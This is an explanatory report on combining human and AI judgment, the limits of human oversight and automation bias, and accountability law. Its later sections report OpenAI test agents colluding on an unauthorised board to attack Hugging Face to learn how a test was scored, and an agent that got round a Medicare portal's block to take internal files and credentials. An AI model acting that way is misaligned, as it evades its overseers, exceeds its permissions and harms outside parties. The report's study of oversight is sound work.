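With equal weights, this is 6.25 + 25 = 31.25, which is worse than the AI's 25. With a weight of 0.2 for the person, it is 16 + 4 = 20, which is better than either alone. The small weight adds little of the person's larger error but still shrinks the AI's error by a fifth. Any weight for the person between 0 and 0.4 would beat the AI alone, so a rough estimate of the right weight is enough here.

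Correlated errors leave less room for improvement. If the correlation is r, the variance gains another term, 2w(1 − w) × r × 5 × 10. For a very small w, the AI's part of the variance falls by about 50w and the new term adds about 100rw. The person therefore helps only if r is below 0.5. In general, the weaker judge can help if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger one:

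| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the person | Variance at that weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 20.0 | 31.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 23.9 | 38.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25.0 | 43.75 |

When the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's is above 0.5, the best weight on the person's answer is negative, which means using that answer as a clue to the error they share. This works in theory but requires a very reliable estimate of the correlation.

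Someone also has to set the weights before the answers are known, and can estimate them only from past cases. A weight of 0.2, chosen on the assumption that the errors are independent, makes the combined forecast worse than the AI's once the correlation between the errors passes about 0.31. Thirty past cases are too few to rule out a correlation that high with much confidence. Even if the errors were independent, a sample of that size would show a correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2 more than a quarter of the time. The estimates also go out of date when the company replaces its model.

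A different weighting probably wouldn't have made the Kickstarter combination noticeably better than Gemini alone. If the rankings behaved roughly like ordinary scores, the best investor could have helped only if their ranking's correlation with Gemini's was below 0.45/0.74, or 0.61. The combined result of 0.67 implies it was about 0.58. The best weight for the investor would then have been only a few per cent, and the combined correlation would still have rounded to 0.74.

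### Open forecasting tournaments

Tournaments on world events cover a wider range of questions, and AI has been catching up quickly. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) pooled forecasts from twelve language models and found that they rivalled the median forecast in a tournament with 925 human participants on Metaculus, a forecasting website. In February 2026, Metaculus reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027.

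The gap then closed faster than that on some measures. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on the institute's own changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

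*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, cautions that these cups are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. AI is also less proven on conditional questions, such as how a cut in police funding would affect crime. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) says that AI did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier, and that specialists thought it still trailed the best human forecasters.

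*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* also found that averaging human and machine forecasts gave more accurate results than showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and letting them update their forecasts. But those models are now old, and none of the 2026 results includes a score for combined human and AI forecasts, so they don't show whether people still improve on the best AI. Human and AI entrants are also less separate than the rankings suggest. *Telling the Future* notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information. The people who build the AI forecasters choose their data, combine models from different companies and test instructions on past questions. As in freestyle chess, some of the human skill now goes into setting up the machine. A direct test of whether people still add anything would use one season's questions to decide how much weight to give people and AI, then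 score the combined forecasts on the next season's questions.

### Reasons other than accuracy

A person may be worth involving even if the best forecast gives their judgment no weight. Apart from any legal duty, an organisation might want people to share what they know, notice when conditions change, set goals, or give the consent a decision needs. More capable AI would weaken some of these reasons more than others.

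Csaszar and colleagues gave everyone the same summaries, which removed the advantage people often get from private information. An investor who has met the founders may know that one of them is about to leave. Tech Times cites a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco in which investors said that building relationships and assessing founders would remain human work. They have an interest in believing this, and the Kickstarter study didn't test it. A stronger AI could ask the investor what she knows and then make the forecast itself. Private information is therefore a reason to consult people, but not necessarily to let them overrule the AI. Local information isn't always easier for people to find, either. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. People keep an advantage when someone will confide only in another person, or when they notice something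 that nobody thought to ask about.

People may also notice that conditions have changed and the AI has become unreliable. Suppose a market change in the earlier example raises the standard deviation of the AI's error from 5 to 15, while the person's stays at 10. A system that still gives the person a weight of 0.2 now has a variance of 0.64 × 225 + 0.04 × 100 = 148. Using only her estimate would reduce the variance to 100, a cut of about a third. But another program could also watch for unusual errors, and it wouldn't get tired. The person is useful as a monitor only if she tends to fail at different times from the AI, and the same change may make both unreliable. AI's weakness on conditional questions suggests that people still have some advantage here, though further progress could remove it.

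Goals are different because they determine what counts as a good forecast. The Kickstarter forecasters ranked projects by money raised, but a city that wanted local jobs would need a different ranking. A stronger AI could point out conflicts between the city's aims, or predict what residents would choose after careful thought. That prediction would be correct only if it matched what they would choose, so their preferences would remain the standard even if the AI did all the work. Someone who believes in moral truths that don't depend on what people want might trust a wiser AI to correct the residents' goals. They would need evidence that it was wiser about values, which a record of accurate forecasts doesn't provide.

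Of the things people contribute, consent depends least on who is more capable. If an AI predicts with 99% accuracy that a patient would agree to an operation, the surgeon still doesn't have the patient's consent. A perfect election forecast doesn't give the predicted winner the right to govern. Improvements in AI weaken the case for requiring consent if consent matters only because it usually leads to better results, but not if people have a right to decide about their own bodies and governments.

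People can delegate such decisions, however. A patient might authorise an AI to make routine changes to her treatment, as she might authorise a relative. The AI's authority would then come from her, and she would need to understand roughly what she had handed over and be able to take it back. Consent therefore doesn't require a person to review every decision. Nor can a hospital employee give it for her by approving whatever the AI suggests.

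## Can a human in the loop keep such a system safe?

A human in the loop can reduce the harm an AI system does, but can't reliably keep it safe alone. In experiments, people miss many of the machine's mistakes even when they are trained and free to overrule it. They have even less chance when the danger comes from interactions among many machines.

### What an overseer needs

Suppose a model reports that a scan is clear when the scan shows a tumour. To prevent harm, the doctor who checks the report needs the scan itself as well as the model's answer, the competence to read it, enough time to look, and the authority to reject the answer. She also needs a way to act before the hospital sends the patient home, or she will find the tumour too late.

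*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) puts the requirements more abstractly, holding that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power covers authority and the means to intervene, and epistemic access covers information and competence. It is easier to overlook that the overseer must also be able to keep their attention on the task (self-control) and want to prevent the harm (fitting intentions). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers can't prevent bad intentions but suggests that more satisfying work could encourage good ones.

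A lack of authority may also weaken the other conditions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and felt they had contributed less to the crash than those with one.

### Do people notice the machine's mistakes?

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice that an AI was breaking down. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten, for which the picture on the screen came from a different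 recording than the sound.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others had to give their own answer before seeing it and could then change their minds. The second method, called cognitive forcing, is supposed to make people think for themselves.

Participants got 81% right in the first block and 58% in the last, when the AI was always wrong. There were only two possible answers, so every mistake in the last block matched the AI's answer, and participants agreed with it about 42% of the time. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 reported that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

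Answering first didn't help. In the last block, participants who answered first finished with 52% right, compared with 65% for the others. Their unassisted accuracy had not fallen significantly, but their confidence in their own answers had. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. A real fault might develop more slowly or be less complete, and a doctor in a clinic could examine the patient but would probably also be busier.

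Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors scored 84.9% on average with unaltered recommendations, and 73.3% when the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

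Expertise offers partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
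|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A hospital would be unlikely to accept a product that was wrong 30% of the time, but a more accurate one wouldn't necessarily be easier to oversee, because people are bad at watching for rare events. Such watching takes sustained attention, which psychologists call vigilance. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes its decline over time as well documented. According to *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, even highly trained lifeguards become markedly less vigilant within ten minutes of continuous watching. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* notes that automation turns operators into passive supervisors of systems that very rarely fail but need critical help when they do.

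People can also miss more of a machine's mistakes when correcting them takes effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's accepted more wrong figures than those who did not. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A hospital that makes doctors fill in a form each time they overrule a model may therefore discourage them from correcting its mistakes.

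Automation bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found that AI generally improved the work of 28 pathology experts, but that the experts gave up a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one about 7% of the time. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common.

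*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work. Many of the other participants were online workers who had little reason to check carefully. In real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help and notes by doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

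### How much time does a reviewer have?

A reviewer who works for eight hours without a break and has 60 outputs to check can spend 8 minutes on each. If the reviewer instead oversaw 20 AI agents that each produced 60 outputs, they would have 1,200 to check and 24 seconds for each.

Experiments suggest that even 8 minutes can be too short. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people small programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

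Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on repairs, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have been enough to catch the missed defects. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people.

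Participants also could not tell when they had checked enough. They rated their confidence after 43 of the tasks in which they had missed a defect, and 34 of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

If each review takes 10.8 minutes, one person can review 44 outputs in eight hours, so reviewing 1,200 would take 27 people. If a company instead had one person review a random sample of 44, and 12 of the 1,200 outputs were defective, there would be a 64% chance that the sample contained none of them ((1 − 44/1,200)¹² = 0.64). Sampling is a good way to estimate how often the agents make mistakes over several weeks, but it can't stop most individual mistakes. A good deferral rule would stop more of them by choosing which outputs a person needs to review.

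A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its outputs and the other 29.6%. For 1,200 outputs, that is a difference of about 115 reviews.

### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

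If people often fail as overseers, a law that relies on them may give false reassurance. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world. Some restrict only decisions that a machine makes entirely by itself, some stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice, and some require "meaningful" human review. Green argues that:

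1. These policies let a government use a controversial algorithm as long as a person oversees it.
2. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them.
3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.

Green adds that policies requiring human oversight let agencies and vendors shift blame onto junior staff. He would still allow agencies to use algorithms, but an agency would first have to justify the use in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval.

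Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight can reduce harm if organisations design it properly. They accept that poor oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They recommend assigning the oversight role deliberately, training people for it, and judging it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. They would also have developers watch for gradual decline across many cases and have compliance officers enforce the rules.

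Part of this disagreement is about what "oversight" means. Green uses the term only for a person's judgment during a particular decision, while much of what Gaube and colleagues propose happens at other times. Their framework is also a plan for good oversight, but they don't measure how much harm it prevents.

The heart-sound experiment suggests that whether a person who checks each decision does any good depends on what would happen otherwise. When the AI failed completely, participants got 58% right, much better than the AI's zero but worse than they did unassisted. When it was working well, they got 81% right, compared with 90% for the AI. If a hospital would have used the AI anyway, a reviewer protects patients against its worst failures. If the hospital would otherwise have left the decisions to doctors, an oversight rule that leads it to adopt an unreliable AI may leave patients worse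 off, as Green fears.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The requirement doesn't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

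Article 14 covers information and the means to intervene, and a separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither sets a minimum time for each decision, so it is unclear whether a reviewer with 24 seconds would satisfy the law. The evidence also suggests that awareness of automation bias won't be enough. The doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically, and the participants in the heart-sound experiment could override the AI on every recording. Unless an organisation tests how many failures its overseers catch, it could meet many of the design requirements and still have overseers who miss most of them.

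### Why safe members don't guarantee a safe group

A reviewer who checks one machine's output at a time could approve every output correctly and still miss a danger that appears only when the outputs are combined. Hemmatian and colleagues give the example of trading algorithms that destabilise markets because they behave alike. A program that sells shares when the price drops may protect one fund, but if a thousand funds use it, their sales lower the price further and trigger more sales. Yasseri and colleagues mention programs on Wikipedia that developed long-running conflicts with one another.

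*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) showed a group effect of this kind in a simple game played by groups of 24 to 200 AI agents based on language models. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list and earned points if they picked the same one. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds, yet the groups settled on shared names without central control. Some names won much more often than others, even when agents tested individually had shown no preference. A small minority that always used a different name could sometimes make the whole group switch.

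A hypothetical example shows how unbiased agents can form a biased group. Suppose 24 agents start evenly split between names A and B. Whenever two agents with different names meet, one adopts the other's name, and A wins 60% of these meetings. The group will settle on A about 99% of the time (1/(1 + (0.4/0.6)¹²) = 0.992). Testing only each agent's first choice would reveal no bias, because the bias appears only after a disagreement.

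The names in this experiment were harmless, and the models are now old. But agents working together caused real damage in July 2026, when a group that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

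The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). By then it was too late for anyone at OpenAI to prevent the attack, whatever their competence or authority. It would also have been impractical for one person to read the messages as they appeared, because 70,000 messages at 24 seconds each would take about 58 eight-hour days.

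The totals from the incident show that developers can't assume agents are isolated when they judge whether a group is safe. But we can't tell from the totals how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face if they had been unable to communicate, so the incident doesn't prove that they would have been safe separately.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

AI can help reviewers decide where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in three of them. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an interval from 1.4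 to 13.9. This is good evidence that such help can work, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. If all three models made the same mistake, the light would mislead the doctor.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) concluded that helping people judge an AI that is usually right remains difficult. It drew on two studies of scalable oversight, the methods for supervising AI on work that people struggle to check themselves.

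Software can do the checking instead. In Anthropic's comparison, the classifier that approves most of Claude Code's actions stopped 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while human testers stopped 143, according to Hyrax, a software vendor. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic says that automatic review matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, but it was testing its own product. The classifier still missed 116 commands, and adding the testers' review would have reduced this only to about 100 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's.

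The theoretical case for human oversight is stronger when the person and the AI check for hazards independently. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a hazard only 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4). But if the person relies on the AI and starts catching only 50%, both miss 20% (0.5 × 0.4), the same as the person originally missed alone. The gain also disappears if the AI misses everything the person misses.

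Independence therefore has to last until someone combines the answers. In the heart-sound experiment, half the participants gave their own answer first, but they could abandon it once they saw the AI's. Berger and colleagues simulated a method that avoids this by sending disagreements to a second person who never sees the AI's answer, and it was more accurate than ordinary AI advice. The AI Act already requires something similar for one use, remote biometric identification such as facial recognition. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. But if both start from the same match, they may share a bias towards accepting it.

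Limits on an agent's permissions don't depend on a person paying attention. An agent with no access to a hospital's prescribing system can't change a prescription, however convincing its reasons sound. Anthropic considers isolating an agent's tools safe but hard to maintain, because engineers have to configure each new capability. The case for such limits is based more on how computers work than on controlled trials. It also assumes that the limits work, and they failed in the Hugging Face incident.

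Pauses at set points are common, but there is less evidence that they work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. A pause helps only if the reviewer checks carefully. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people caught 50% of silent defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest, as does the falling catch rate in Anthropic's comparison, that pauses should be saved for plans and for actions that are hard to reverse. A hospital could also plant known errors among the real outputs to measure how many its reviewers catch, which might also keep them alert.

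Group-level testing has the least evidence that it prevents harm. The naming game shows that it can reveal biases that tests of individual agents miss, but developers can't predict from one group how a larger or differently connected group will behave. They would have to run agents together at a realistic scale, let them communicate, and include a few that try to mislead the rest. Such a test needs limits that work even if the agents cooperate to get around them, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

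## Who is accountable when people and machines act together?

When people and machines cause harm together, the people and organisations involved have to answer for it, because a machine can't apologise, own money or go to prison. Deciding which person or organisation should answer is often hard, partly because "accountable" can mean several things.

### Causing harm, deserving blame, explaining and paying

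Suppose a hospital's model reports that a scan is clear. A doctor who has 24 seconds for each scan signs the report, and a tumour goes untreated for a year. The patient could ask:

- **Who caused this?** The model's error and the doctor's signature both contributed, and so did the manager who allowed so little time. People can cause harm without being careless.
- **Who deserves blame?** Only someone who did wrong without a good excuse. The doctor may have an excuse if she couldn't refuse the workload.
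- **Who has to explain it?** The hospital does, even if nobody there did anything wrong.
- **Who has to pay?** It may be an insurer that had no part in the events.

Confusing explanation, blame and compensation can leave the patient with nothing. A hospital may refuse to explain what happened because it thinks an explanation would admit blame, or refuse to pay because nobody can identify who was at fault.

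### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), because large teams and several companies usually build a system together. She also warned that people use the computer as a scapegoat.

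A group can make harm more likely as well as harder to trace. Suppose five people could each catch a fault in the hospital's model: its developer, the buyer, the IT manager, the head of department and the doctor. If each independently catches 60% of such faults, all five miss a fault about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But if each relaxes because four others are checking, and catches 20%, all five miss it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

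Blame is hard to divide among the five people, but their number doesn't excuse them all. Each can truthfully say that the fault got through only because the other four missed it too. But any one of them could have halved the risk, to 16% (0.4 × 0.8⁴), by checking properly.

An AI on a team is one more member that people may assume has done the checking. Hemmatian and colleagues mention clinical teams that are wrong about whether a person or a machine is responsible for a particular judgment, which leaves blind spots in their diagnoses.

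### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a learning machine can leave nobody responsible, even if it has only one manufacturer and one operator. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer fixes how it behaves and describes this in a manual, and an operator who ignores the manual answers for the result.
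3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it follows, so its manufacturer can't predict everything it will do.
4. The operator can't predict or control all of it either.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, neither of them is responsible, and the machine can't take their place.

The third premise has held up well, since developers can't fully predict a language model's behavior even after it has stopped learning. The first premise is more doubtful, because it doesn't specify how much knowledge and control are enough. A dog's owner can't predict whom it will bite, but can still be held accountable for letting it loose in a playground.

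Deborah Johnson made a related objection in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), arguing that whether a gap appears depends on how people choose to design machines and assign responsibility for them. Developers who can't predict a machine's behaviour usually know this, and they can test it for longer or restrict what it can do. The organisation that deploys it chooses which cases to give it, and managers choose how much time people have to oversee it. The developers, the organisation and the managers can all answer for those choices.

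This reply doesn't remove the gap completely. Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly and warns users about its weaknesses, but it still does a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, as may also be true when a patient reacts badly to a well-tested drug. Blame can also be out of proportion to the harm, as when someone skips one minor test and a hundred people die. Matthias's argument is strongest for these cases, but it concerns blame, and a society can still decide who must explain what happened and who must pay for the harm.

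### The person nearest the machine

When an automated system fails, people sometimes blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. Many accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors.

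On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

The vehicle's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing. The system detected that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but engineers had programmed it to wait a second before braking, to prevent hard braking after false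 alarms. It sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left, too late for anyone to react.

Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about a second before the impact. Police said her phone was streaming a television show, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

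Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. In simulations by Volvo, which made the car, the factory system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations. A few months earlier, Uber had also cut the operators in each vehicle from two to one, and it rarely checked its recordings of operators at work.

The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

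| | Vasquez | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Part in causing the death | Wasn't watching the road | Built a system that failed to recognise Herzberg, and switched off the factory braking |
| Criminal case | Charged with negligent homicide in 2020; pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 | Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company |
| Consequence | Three years' supervised probation | An undisclosed settlement with Herzberg's family |

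The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's description. Vasquez had more control than the word "crumple" suggests, because she could have watched the road. But Uber gave one person a monotonous job that people are known to do badly, then hardly checked whether she was doing it. She probably deserved some blame, but she was the only one who faced criminal punishment. The problem of many hands may help explain this, since it is easier to prove that one driver was careless than to prove a crime by a company whose decisions were spread among many employees.

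### Meaningful human control

Vasquez could have taken over the car at any time, but that doesn't settle whether people really controlled it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
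- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use. This person must understand what the system can do, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A system can meet the tracking condition without anyone steering it. A driverless car, for example, could meet it by reliably stopping for people. Uber's car did not, because its system considered someone a likely pedestrian only near a crossing, while drivers have a reason to avoid hitting pedestrians anywhere. The system did respond to one human reason, the engineers' wish to avoid braking for false alarms, so applying the condition requires deciding which reasons matter most.

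The tracing condition is harder to judge. Vasquez knew that people could hold her responsible for a crash, but she may not have known how badly the system handled pedestrians away from crossings. Engineers were better placed to know this, but they may not have expected to be held responsible for a crash. If no single person understood both the system's limits and their own responsibility, tracing failed too. The managers who put one operator in each car probably came closest.

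A company could try to satisfy the tracing condition with little effort by explaining the system's faults to the operator and telling her that she is responsible. This would make the moral crumple zone official policy. The tracking condition helps prevent this because it would still require the car to stop for pedestrians.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act gives duties to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. For a high-risk system, a deployer must:

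- follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system;
- make sure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose;
- monitor the system, stop using it if it seems dangerous, and report serious incidents;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them;
- tell workers before using such a system in their workplace.

The EU has postponed these duties and the Act's oversight requirement to December 2027 for listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date would normally apply to a scan-reading model sold as a medical device. The Act's bans on certain uses have applied to deployers since February 2025. Since 2 August 2026, deployers have also had to disclose deepfakes in most cases.

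A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's heavier duties. For most of the listed uses, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's part in a decision that seriously affects them. Regulators can fine organisations that break the rules, but an injured person has to seek compensation under other laws.

The EU's new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is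 likely.

The directive deals with part of the problem of many hands by letting an injured person claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies, which can then argue among themselves about who owes what. But it covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, and it doesn't generally make a hospital liable for using a sound product badly. A patient whose doctor had only 24 seconds to read the scan would probably have to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

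A California law, AB 316, addresses the responsibility gap unusually directly. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault, and the court still decides who pays.

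### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Unlike the car in Tempe, the agent had no operator beside it who could take the blame.

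The agent was an experimental model that did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that it was supposed to use published figures to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found another way in and retrieved internal files and unpublished statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had viewed any patient's records.

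Documents released to the Australian parliament show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this sequence, in Australian time:

1. On 19 June the agent entered the portal.
2. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.
3. On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public.
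4. On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff saw the email during a daily check.
5. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

OpenAI took about 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. It attributed the second delay to checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*. The government had not detected the breach itself, and its slow handling of the email added to the delay.

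The early accounts were also unreliable. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but its later statement, according to IT-Online, listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Australia's deputy prime minister first described the agents' contact with three other websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system. A reporting rule should therefore require a quick first notice followed by corrections, since a company that waits until it is certain will report late.

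In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. It said its models had taken actions it did not intend, which is the kind of case Matthias had in mind. But OpenAI chose to give internet access to a model without full safeguards. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, called for a prosecution and argued that the company could simply have disconnected the model, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. The model could not then have done live web research, but OpenAI could have let it search saved copies of public pages instead.

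The delay in reporting is harder to excuse than the breach. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the company didn't have that warning in June. By August it knew what its agents could do and whose website they had entered.

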